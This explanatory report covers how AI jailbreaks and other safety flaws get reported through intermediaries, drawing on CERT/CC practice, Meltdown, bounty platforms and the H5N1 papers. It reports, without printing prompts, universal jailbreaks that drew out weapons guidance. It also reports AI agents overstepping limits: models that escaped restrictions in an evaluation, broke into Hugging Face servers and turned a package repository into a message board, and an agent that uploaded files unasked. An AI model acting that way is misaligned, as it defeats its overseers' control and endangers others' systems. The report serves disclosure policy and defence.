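# Trusted intermediaries for reporting AI safety vulnerabilities: models from biosecurity, cybersecurity and government

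## What does a trusted intermediary do, and when is one needed?

A trusted intermediary receives a report of a dangerous weakness from the person who discovered it, checks it, passes it to people who can repair the weakness, and limits who else learns of it. Software security has relied on such bodies for decades. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken in reports of software flaws since 1988. For AI, the arrangement is new and patchy, although situations that call for it are already common.

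Suppose a researcher outside the AI companies is testing chatbots and finds a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models. Models that normally refuse to help with a weapon will help when asked this way. None of the companies knows, and the researcher can't tell whether anyone else has found it. She can keep quiet, publish it, tell one of the companies, or tell an intermediary.

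### The terms

The researcher is the *finder*, and she has a *finding*, a newly discovered, unpublished fact about a weakness or dangerous capability that someone must decide how to share. Her trick is a *jailbreak*, an input technique that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards should block. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak *universal* if the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. People sometimes also use "universal" for a jailbreak that works on other companies' models, but that is a separate property. The researcher knows that her trick carries over between models, but she would have to test whether it is universal in CNAS's sense.

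The jailbreak works because of a *flaw*, a condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a stated or implied safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already occurred. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces an open-source reporting form, also defines "hazard" and "vulnerability", both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers tend to say "hazard", and security professionals tend to say "vulnerability". The team surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that their scope and vocabulary differed, so a finder may first have to work out what to call her discovery.

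### Four choices

Someone who finds a flaw in a model may be safer staying silent. Probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and she may have no *safe harbour*, meaning a promise or legal rule that shields good-faith finders from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans. Longpre and Appel (2025) report in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers do stay silent. The companies then can't fix the flaw, and their users go on relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. Silence seems hard to defend for jailbreaks, though it could be defended for a technique so obscure that nobody else will stumble on it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already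 public techniques. Other people can do the same, and some of them will have worse intentions.

Publishing a flaw informs every company on the same day, earns the finder credit, and tells users something true about the product. But attackers read the same post, and they have the most to gain from it until the patches arrive. Some finders publish to force a quick fix. But in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre of MIT thinks neither public shaming on social media nor a discreet email that gets lost inside a company ensures a fix.

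Reporting a flaw to one AI developer helps that developer and its users but does little for anyone else. Flaws in one AI system often turn up in others with similar training data or a similar design, and Longpre and colleagues found that companies do not pass reports along by default, so the finder would have to write to each developer. Non-disclosure agreements may prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants in those programmes sign such agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a signatory may warn a second company. Developers may also fail to respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated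 reply.

CERT/CC was the intermediary in a real case close to the imagined one. Two finders reported two jailbreaks that worked on most of the large chatbots with almost identical wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records that CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. Five companies therefore had seven weeks' warning, while X had 17 days. Both finders received public credit.

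CERT/CC recorded a statement from only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek, which classed the matter as a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. It listed the other six as "unknown", with no statement, yet it also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to block the jailbreaks. Microsoft's Copilot is listed among the affected services, but Microsoft has no entry. The warning demonstrably reached seven companies, but an outsider can't tell which of them fixed what. An intermediary of this kind can deliver a warning and set a date, but it has no power to make anyone act.

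The usual method is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the people who can fix a flaw hear of it first, and the finding is published after a fix or an agreed deadline. Until then, the finding is under *embargo*, meaning that everyone who knows about it keeps it confidential. Every extra recipient, including an intermediary, could leak it. CERT/CC advises people to consider shorter embargoes in cases that involve more parties, because the chance of failure "grows dramatically" as more join.

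### Receive, verify, route, limit spread

Receiving reports is one of an intermediary's four functions, and it includes collecting the details a developer needs to fix the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the finder reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and where the finder was. Most reporting forms only have a field for the model's name. A good intermediary collects the rest at the start, while the finder still remembers it and is answering emails.

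To *verify* is to reproduce the behaviour and judge how serious it is. Nobody was in place to do this in June 2026, when US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a newly released Anthropic model, apparently to extract information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS, Anthropic described a potential, narrow jailbreak supported only by verbal evidence, while the administration pointed to a highly credible partner. With the severity still in dispute, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic responded by cutting off public access altogether. The government may have been right about the danger, but there was no standing process that could have shown it.

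A shared scale would shorten such disputes. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

*Routing* a finding means working out who needs it and getting it to them. CERT/CC describe disclosure as a loop in which someone keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. A lone finder is badly placed to answer because she can't see a company's suppliers or customers. European Union law gives this job to public bodies. Under Article 12 of the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), a cybersecurity law, each member state designates one of its computer security incident response teams as a coordinator. The article,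 as reproduced in RGPD's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database*, calls that team a "trusted intermediary" between finder and manufacturer. The team steps in where necessary, at the request of either side. Its tasks include identifying and contacting the entities concerned, assisting the finder and negotiating disclosure timelines.

*Limiting spread* means giving each recipient only what it needs. The embargo is a temporary limit. Some material may have to stay restricted permanently, and the intermediary can then use *managed access*, giving sensitive material only to vetted applicants, with more scrutiny for more dangerous material.

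Intermediaries differ in how much of this they do. A *coordinator* also manages the fix and the timing of publication across several affected parties. A *clearinghouse* is a standing body that collects reports from many sources and distributes them to many recipients. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse for AI that would also act as a coordinator, pay finders, and publish statistics on how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak. They expect researchers, developers and the public to benefit. Both find jailbreaks professionally and have had frustrating dealings with developers, so they are well informed but also have a stake in the outcome. The AI field has little experience yet to test their forecast against.

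### When an intermediary is worth the trouble

An intermediary adds delay and increases the number of people who know the secret. These drawbacks need a justification, which in practice is one of three conditions.

*Several parties are affected.* This is the plainest reason to use an intermediary, and it covers when the parties disclose as well as whether they are notified. In late July 2026 Irregular, a company that runs security tests on AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regards the breaches as one issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed them separately, with Google last. Although all four had been notified, the public learned about a single problem in instalments.

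*Finder and developer distrust each other.* CERT/CC notes that the two sides can disagree even about whether the reported behaviour is reproducible. With jailbreaks, the dispute is more often about severity, and the developer usually decides the rating. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say developers still contest its severity ratings, set repair timelines on their own and give no guarantee that they will act on a finding. Developers also have reason to fear a finder who might publish at any time. A third party helps only if both sides would accept its verdict.

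*The finding is dangerous in itself.* An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Most software flaws stop being hazardous once everyone has installed the patch. When a jailbreak draws out weapons guidance, a patch can stop the prompt from working, but the guidance is as dangerous as before. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, although they dislike sweeping agreements. They would still let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay.

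The imagined researcher certainly meets the first condition and probably meets the third. Whether she meets the second depends on which company she writes to.

### When direct reporting is enough

If none of the three conditions holds, the finder should write directly to the developer. CERT/CC is itself an intermediary, but in *What is Coordination?* it usually recommends trying the vendor first and asking how long a fix will take.

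A case from September 2026 shows direct reporting working well. Researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to find a way into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code repository. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that they proved their access without exploring sensitive information and reported it, and that OpenAI fixed the holes. OpenAI had invited the test and had good reason to want the results. However, the researchers got in through a vulnerability in Discourse, the forum software that OpenAI uses. If the fault lay in Discourse's own code rather than in OpenAI's set-up, Discourse and the other forums using its software needed to know too.

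Many findings about AI don't call for secrecy. Transluce, an independent evaluator, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, much as software researchers do. Only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses fall into this category, such as universal jailbreaks or those tied to cyberattacks and biology. Transluce classes most of what it assesses as behavioural flaws, such as patterns that make a system less reliable or bad for its users' wellbeing.

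A finder can also go to an intermediary after reporting to the developer. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows staff who find flaws in other people's software to go, in certain circumstances, to a national response team or to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, "in addition to, or instead of" the vendor. An outsider who finds a jailbreak should consider the order before reporting it, because if the developer's only channel requires a non-disclosure agreement, signing it may prevent her from going to an intermediary later.

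### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "reporting" an AI problem to mean quite different activities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in May 2026, distinguishes three.

*Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions and mostly happens before anything has gone wrong. For example, a developer might discover a jailbreak in its own tests and warn its competitors, as the Forum's members agreed to do in 2025.

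*Incident reporting* is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred, and the law usually requires it. A notice under Article 73 of the EU AI Act would be an example. A company's own announcements are not incident reporting in this sense. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of unexpected or concerning AI behaviour, including an agent that uploaded files to the internet without asking its user. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* welcomed the step but pointed out that the process remains internal and voluntary.

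*Incident response* is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, often under severe time pressure. It includes tracing and closing the routes that intruders used. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around their restrictions during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then had to establish how this happened. According to Rai, its investigators found that the agents had turned an internal package repository into a message board, and that one of them had found Hugging Face credentials exposed online.

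A trusted intermediary's work is mainly information sharing, since it handles findings that may not yet have hurt anyone. But the researcher's jailbreak becomes part of an incident as soon as somebody uses it to cause harm, so an intermediary needs a rule for what happens then. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. That incentive is real, although the Forum's members are the companies that would carry the duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. The Forum also cautions that a mechanism for receiving reports is no substitute for the capacity to act on them, which fits the case of the seven companies that CERT/CC notified in 2025.

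### Seven questions for any channel

Labels such as "bounty programme" or "clearinghouse" reveal little about what will happen to a finder or her finding. The answers to these questions do:

1. Who may report? Some channels take anyone, even anonymously, and others only people they have vetted.
2. What protects them from a lawsuit, a prosecution or a banned account?
3. Who verifies the finding? It matters a great deal whether the developer grades its own failure.
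4. Whom does the channel tell: one developer, every affected developer, a government?
5. When does the finding become public, and can the developer postpone that date indefinitely?
6. What stays restricted even after publication, and who may still apply to see it?
7. Who pays for the channel and who governs it, and could either of them bury a report?

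## How does a cybersecurity coordinator take a flaw from discovery to fix?

CERT/CC publishes its procedure, so we can trace how it would handle a hypothetical report. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free software library that opens image files. An attacker could use a specially made image to take control of the program that opens it. Two volunteers maintain the library, and several companies have built it into phones, printers and hospital scanners. The researcher wrote to the volunteers a month ago and has heard nothing, so she reports the flaw to CERT/CC.

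### From the report form to the advisory

A reporter starts by filling in CERT/CC's web form. Longpre and colleagues counted 13 required fields on it, compared with four on OpenAI's form for security flaws. CERT/CC's form is one of only three, out of the 12 they studied, that let a reporter stay anonymous. But anonymity limits what a reporter can do afterward. CERT/CC runs its cases on an online platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), and warns that a reporter without an account there can't talk to vendors or receive updates.

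CERT/CC promises a response within three days. Its analysts try to verify the report and then decide whether to take the case. CERT/CC says they turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, they also consider whether they could add anything. They might decline a case about a flaw in one company's product if the company has a responsive security team. They would probably accept the image library flaw, because the researcher can't reach the people who could fix it and doesn't know which products contain the library.

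Nobody else has a full list of those products either. CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* (multiparty coordinated vulnerability disclosure) describes tracking components that many vendors share as an unsolved problem, although software bills of materials, which list a product's components, may help. The analysts start with the vendors they know of and add others as the case goes on. Each vendor logs in to VINCE and reads the report. CERT/CC then asks whether the vulnerability is real, whether a recent or coming release addresses it, when a fix might otherwise be ready, and whether the vendor needs more information.

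More people may learn of the flaw at this stage than the researcher expects. Before publication, CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. That can include vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected, outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure and CERT/CC's own sponsors. The US Defense Department was funding the centre when *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported on its disclosure policy. A researcher who would prefer that no government learn of the flaw should consider this before submitting it.

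CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and it allows more time when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Vendors can negotiate, but CERT/CC makes the final decision on when it publishes.

The 45-day deadline dates from October 2000 and had critics from the start. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting for a fix would help attackers, who "don't need 45 days". He also thought CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides of the debate. CERT/CC argues that a shorter limit wouldn't produce faster fixes, because large organisations already struggle to meet 45 days. It also rejects open-ended secrecy, because finders who don't expect responsible publication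 often go public to pressure the vendor. The length of the deadline is a judgement, and other organisations have chosen differently. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days with no extensions, or seven days if the security company finds that attackers are exploiting the flaw.

Before publication, the flaw gets its own reference number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The number lets the library's volunteers, the scanner's manufacturer and a hospital's IT department know that they are discussing the same flaw. It doesn't indicate severity. Organisations authorised as CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and CERT/CC lets a vendor with that status number its own flaws. CERT/CC assigns the number itself if no affected vendor is a numbering authority, if the vendor declines, or if several vendors can't agree on who should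 assign it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported 327,000 records in the catalogue and 502 numbering authorities. The non-profit MITRE runs the catalogue with money from CISA, under a contract that nearly lapsed in 2025.

One or two weeks before the publication date, CERT/CC sends the vendors and the researcher a draft of its advisory, called a Vulnerability Note. The final version explains the flaw and how to get the fix, credits the researcher unless she objects, and reproduces vendors' statements word for word, including those that dispute CERT/CC's analysis. Where possible, companies that build on the library receive the patch privately before the note is published.

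The researcher has agreed that CERT/CC decides what appears on its own site, but she still owns her information and may publish it elsewhere at any time. The embargo therefore depends on her continuing to think the process is working.

### When a vendor is silent or slow

If the volunteers never reply, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that use their library, sends the volunteers a reminder, and then publishes the flaw, which is the strongest measure it has. Publishing without a patch still helps some users. A hospital, for example, could take its scanners off the network until a fix arrives. But attackers would learn of the flaw on the same day.

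A slow vendor can be a harder case than a silent one. Suppose four of five companies have a fix ready and want to publish, while the fifth is still working. Publishing exposes the fifth company's customers, and waiting leaves everyone else's customers without a patch that already exists. CERT/CC reports no clear consensus on what to do. Coordinators seem to go with the majority unless they know of a reason not to, such as the fifth company having most of the users or supplying the most dangerous equipment. That seems sensible, but a small vendor then can't count on the embargo lasting until it is ready.

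### Six events and the order they come in

It is hard to judge a coordinator's performance from a single case, since an embargo may hold only because no attacker was looking. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, addressed this by working out every possible order of six events in a disclosure. CERT/CC has since added their model to its documentation, where *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines the events roughly as follows.

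| Event | Letter | It has happened when |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | V | the vendor knows of the flaw, by whatever route |
| Fix ready | F | the vendor has a fix that users could install if they knew of it |
| Fix deployed | D | the fix is in place on the affected systems |
| Public aware | P | the public knows of the flaw |
| Exploit public | X | someone has published a method of attack that others can reproduce |
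| Attacks observed | A | there is evidence of an attack that used the flaw |

CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* gives 32 possible states for the six events, rather than 2⁶ = 64, because some events must happen before others. A vendor must know about a flaw (V) before it can prepare a fix (F), and the fix must exist before anyone can install it (D), so these three events can combine in only four ways. The other three can combine in all eight ways, which gives 4 × 8 = 32 states.

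The six events can occur in 720 orders, each called a *history*. Since V must come before F and F before D, only 120 of these are possible. Two further rules, set out in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*, reduce the number to 70. Householder and Spring assume that vendors know at least as much as the public, so if the public learns of a flaw before the vendor does, the vendor must learn of it next. They also assume that the public learns of a flaw once an exploit is published, so if X comes before P, P must follow immediately. Attacks can come at any point, because an attacker may have an unpublished exploit.

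Some histories are better than others, and Householder and Spring list 12 preferences about which of two events should come first. Nine are that each of the vendor's steps (V, F and D) should come before the public knows about the flaw (P), before an exploit appears (X) and before attacks begin (A). The other three are that P should come before X, P before A, and X before A.

Suppose the image library's case goes well. CERT/CC reaches the volunteers (V), they write a fix (F), and the advisory comes out on the agreed date (P). Users install the fix (D). Some weeks later somebody publishes working attack code (X), and criminals try it on the few machines that nobody updated (A). The model treats deployment as a single yes or no, a simplification CERT/CC acknowledges. The history V, F, P, D, X, A satisfies 11 of the 12 preferences. The exception is the preference that the fix be in place before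 the public hears of the flaw. That is hard to achieve when users install their own updates, because they have to know about a fix to install it. It is much easier when a company runs the software on its own servers.

CERT/CC's *A Random Walk through CVD States* estimates how likely a history is by luck alone. Nobody can observe a world in which people disclose flaws without any skill, as the paper acknowledges, so its model assumes that every permitted event is equally likely at each step. At the start of this history, four events are possible (V, P, X or A), so V has a chance of 1/4. Four events are also possible after V, when F becomes available, and after F, when D does. Three remain after P and two after D, so the whole history has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/384, or about 0.26%. The most likely history, with a probability of 1/8, is far worse: an exploit appears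 first, the public and then the vendor learn of the flaw from it, and attacks begin before there is a fix.

CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* turns this baseline into a score for each preference:

α = (observed frequency − frequency expected by chance) / (1 − frequency expected by chance)

A score of 1 means the preferred order always occurred, and 0 means it occurred no more often than by chance. By chance alone, a vendor would be expected to learn of a flaw before attacks in 75% of cases. A vendor that does so for 70% of flaws scores (0.70 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −0.2, which is worse than chance.

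CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the model to 2,694 vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew about the flaw in 2,610 cases, or 97%, compared with the 11% expected by chance. Those totals produce a score of about 0.965. (CERT/CC's overall figure of 0.969 appears to be the raw success rate, but the difference is too small to matter.) The fix also came before any observed attack in 99% of cases.

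Microsoft clearly beats the baseline, but the baseline is low. "Skill" here also includes everything other than chance, such as a lack of interested attackers. The data omit flaws that Microsoft knew about but never patched, and attacks that nobody noticed. The score is probably more useful for comparing vendors or years than for judging whether anyone is good at disclosure.

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

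A high score doesn't show why a vendor was quick. The best-known evidence that publicity plays a part comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The paper combines records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service, to compare flaws that the public knew about with flaws that only the vendor knew about. The data are from 2001–2003, according to The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that plotted them.

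The comparison measures the chance, at any given moment, that a vendor will release a patch for a flaw it hasn't yet fixed. Disclosure made that chance nearly two and a half times as high. An earlier conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase at 137% and found that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. In a hypothetical example, if a vendor has a 2% chance of patching a given flaw on any day, half of its flaws will have a patch after about 34 days. If disclosure raises that daily chance by 137%, half will have one after about 14 days.

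The same research also offers evidence in favour of intermediaries, since vendors responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors or gave them useful analysis. Both explanations are plausible, but CERT/CC also chooses its cases, and it may have chosen ones that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

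This is decent evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but weaker evidence for a 45-day deadline. The study measured the effect of actual disclosure, while a deadline works mainly through the threat of it. Flaws weren't made public at random, so the public ones may have differed in ways the study couldn't adjust for. A fast patch may also be a bad one, and it doesn't protect users until they install it. Instant disclosure had the largest measured effect on speed, but it also gives attackers the longest head start. Patch dates don't show how much harm attackers do in that time, which a policy-maker would need to know. The data are also more than 20 years old, from a time when vendors had less practice at releasing updates.

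### Meltdown and Spectre

CERT/CC's rules apply only to the cases it runs. In 2017 and 2018, a group of vendors coordinated one of the largest embargoes in computing history without it, covering Meltdown and Spectre. These were processor design flaws that let a program read memory it should not have been able to access. They affected most of the world's computers and phones, and might have let one customer on a shared cloud server read another's secrets.

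Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, reported the problem to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but it agreed to wait much longer because the fixes required deep changes to operating systems. The companies settled on 9 January 2018 as the publication date. In the meantime, two other teams discovered Meltdown independently, so secrecy offered less protection than those involved might have hoped.

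The chipmakers largely decided who else would hear about the flaws early. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the main Linux developers were included because they had to write or install the repairs. Intel later told members of Congress that it had held off informing US-CERT, the US government's response team at the time, because it had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Many smaller cloud companies had to work out their exposure after the news broke, and some shared what they knew in a chat group. The makers of OpenBSD, a free operating system with a strong reputation for security, also got no warning. CERT/CC itself learned of the flaws when the public did. It first advised readers to replace their processors, but soon corrected this to recommend software updates.

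The embargo broke six days early. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change that would slow computers down. In late December an AMD engineer hinted at the reason on a public mailing list. On 2 January 2018 journalists reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips, and the companies disclosed everything the next day. Some of the repairs still weren't ready after seven months. Later in January Intel asked customers to stop installing its first updates because they were making some machines restart without warning.

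A neutral coordinator might not have kept the flaw secret any better, since the repair itself revealed it, but it would probably have chosen a different list of companies to warn. Intel and its partners favoured companies that could help with the repair, which is reasonable up to a point, and those were mostly the largest. Small cloud providers had nothing to offer the chipmakers in return for a warning, even though their customers were just as exposed.

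### What bounty platforms add

Many finders never deal with a coordinator, because a company has invited them to report through a bounty platform. HackerOne, founded in 2012, and its competitor Bugcrowd run reporting programmes for other organisations. Anthropic takes security reports through HackerOne, and OpenAI through Bugcrowd. The platform supplies a reporting form, staff who can weed out duplicates and mistakes, and a way to pay people in many countries. It also keeps a record of each finder's past work, which helps a company decide whose report to read first. Finders get money, a reputation and some assurance that a person will read their report.

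The organisations that receive the reports pay for all this. They decide which systems are in scope, how much to pay for a flaw and, within the platform's rules, when a finder may talk about it. A platform also needs finders, so it has some reason to treat them fairly. But nobody pays it to warn a customer's competitors that they have the same flaw, or to publish when the customer would rather wait. Some programmes, including several AI bounties, forbid publication altogether, and VulnCheck refuses to take part in them.

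Uber is an extreme example of what can happen when the customer controls the process. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million of its riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its HackerOne programme, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and didn't tell the public or regulators for a year. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Bounty programmes aren't meant to pay extortionists, but the payment could pass for an ordinary reward because the arrangement was private between Uber and the hackers.

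### Current practice

In July 2026, CISA and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which advises software makers and online services on several of these disputes. It recommends that companies let anyone report, consider accepting anonymous reports, and reply within two or three business days. Companies should offer researchers safe harbour, for which the agencies supply sample wording, and avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements. The guide also advises against *silent fixes*, in which a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know why it matters.

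The agencies set no standard length for embargoes. They recommend that the supplier and researcher agree on a period and adjust it as the fix progresses. They also warn that a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw on their own. Like CERT/CC, they worry about embargoes with many participants, and Meltdown illustrates both concerns.

The agencies also recommend intermediaries. A national response team can serve as a supplier's main contact for researchers, or stand in for a disclosure programme that the supplier doesn't have. The agencies consider third-party coordinators especially suited to cases with many vendors. They are more cautious about bounty platforms, and say a supplier may hire one but should first check that neither the platform nor any coordinator it uses would block disclosure through a non-disclosure agreement. The advice is not binding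 by itself, but US federal agencies already have to publish disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on suppliers.

Reports of a security problem at CISA itself had recently gone astray. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) recounts how Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found access keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered. He also tried CISA's disclosure platform, but it handles flaws that affect the wider community rather than CISA's own systems. CISA learned of the problem on 15 May 2026, when a journalist asked about it. The agency published an account of the episode six days before the joint guidance, and admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

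Clear channels will also attract more reports, and numbers are already rising quickly. By mid-April 2026 the CVE catalogue was growing by 174 records a day, up from 132 in 2025, according to a Cisco analyst cited by Infosecurity Magazine. He expected about 70,000 new records in 2026, up from 48,000 the year before. Some of the pressure comes from AI tools that search for flaws, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in July that disclosure on this scale was overwhelming software maintainers. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's coordination work, says that some of the tools find valid vulnerabilities while others perhaps find things of less value. A project like the invented image library would receive both kinds of report, and one of its two volunteers would have to read each one to tell which it was.

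## How does biosecurity handle findings too dangerous to publish in full?

Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous organisms and toxins away from people who would misuse them. Its specialists often can't fix a problem and then publish it, as CERT/CC does with software, because many of their findings have no fix. If a laboratory works out how to make a virus spread more easily, a vaccine would take months or years and never reach everyone, so a description of how to make the virus could still help an attacker ten years later.

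Such a finding may need to stay restricted for decades. That is hard on defenders, who in biology are a wider group than a short list of vendors and include vaccine makers, health ministries and laboratories that watch for new strains in dozens of countries. Somebody has to decide which of them may see the finding, and in 2011 nobody had a system for doing so.

### The bird flu papers

That autumn, two teams had altered H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but kills many of those it infects. The altered viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his manuscript to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had sent his to Nature. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, and the National Science Advisory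 Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on such research, reviewed the manuscripts before publication.

The experiments showed for the first time that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Health authorities needed to know this, but the details might let someone else build such a virus. In December the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would enable misuse. The advice wasn't binding, but NIH accepted it and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

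The missing details would still have had to reach the scientists and officials who could use them. Somebody would have had to store the material, judge applicants from many countries and hold them to secrecy. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) calls for a mechanism for this and says that many of the obstacles were legal. Export controls are one likely obstacle. US rules largely exempt information that anyone can read, but they can apply to unpublished information sent to selected foreigners. Publishing a paper can therefore be legally simpler than sending its key pages to a flu laboratory abroad. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his revised paper to Science. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, sees a similar problem for AI companies today, because sharing a controlled finding can expose them to civil and criminal penalties,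 which makes keeping quiet safer.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought experts together to discuss the studies. The researchers presented unpublished data at the meeting, clarified their findings and then revised their manuscripts. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to review the revised manuscripts and question the researchers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific revisions.

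The majority gave several reasons for the change. They no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help laboratories spot dangerous strains and help governments choose vaccines. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and would cooperate less on flu. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said his team had been able to explain how little separated circulating viruses from ones that could spread this way. That small gap is a good reason to watch for the change in nature, but it also suggests an attacker would have less work to do.

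The six dissenters had read the same manuscript and thought it was "immediately and directly enabling". In their view, Fouchier's altered virus appeared as harmful as the natural strain it came from. They also doubted the promised benefits, since existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread, and wild viruses might evolve along a different path. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

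The board had new evidence, so its reversal is defensible. But its 18 advisers could read the manuscript and question its author, and they still couldn't agree on whether it described a dangerous virus. They also had no practical way to show it to flu laboratories without showing it to everyone. The majority expected findings unfit for wide release to emerge "in the very near future", and urged the US government to build a system for sharing them selectively. The board also thought institutions should look for such risks while research is under way, rather than wait for a finished manuscript. Both papers came out within three months of the vote.

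### Ordering a regulated virus in pieces

Some biosecurity weaknesses can be fixed because they lie in the safeguards around biology rather than in biology itself. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online, and many suppliers check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group formed in 2009, have promised to do so. The US government also restricts who may possess certain pathogens and toxins, called *select agents*, and some of the DNA that can produce them. Those rules cover intact DNA but not the fragments from which a skilled person could assemble it.

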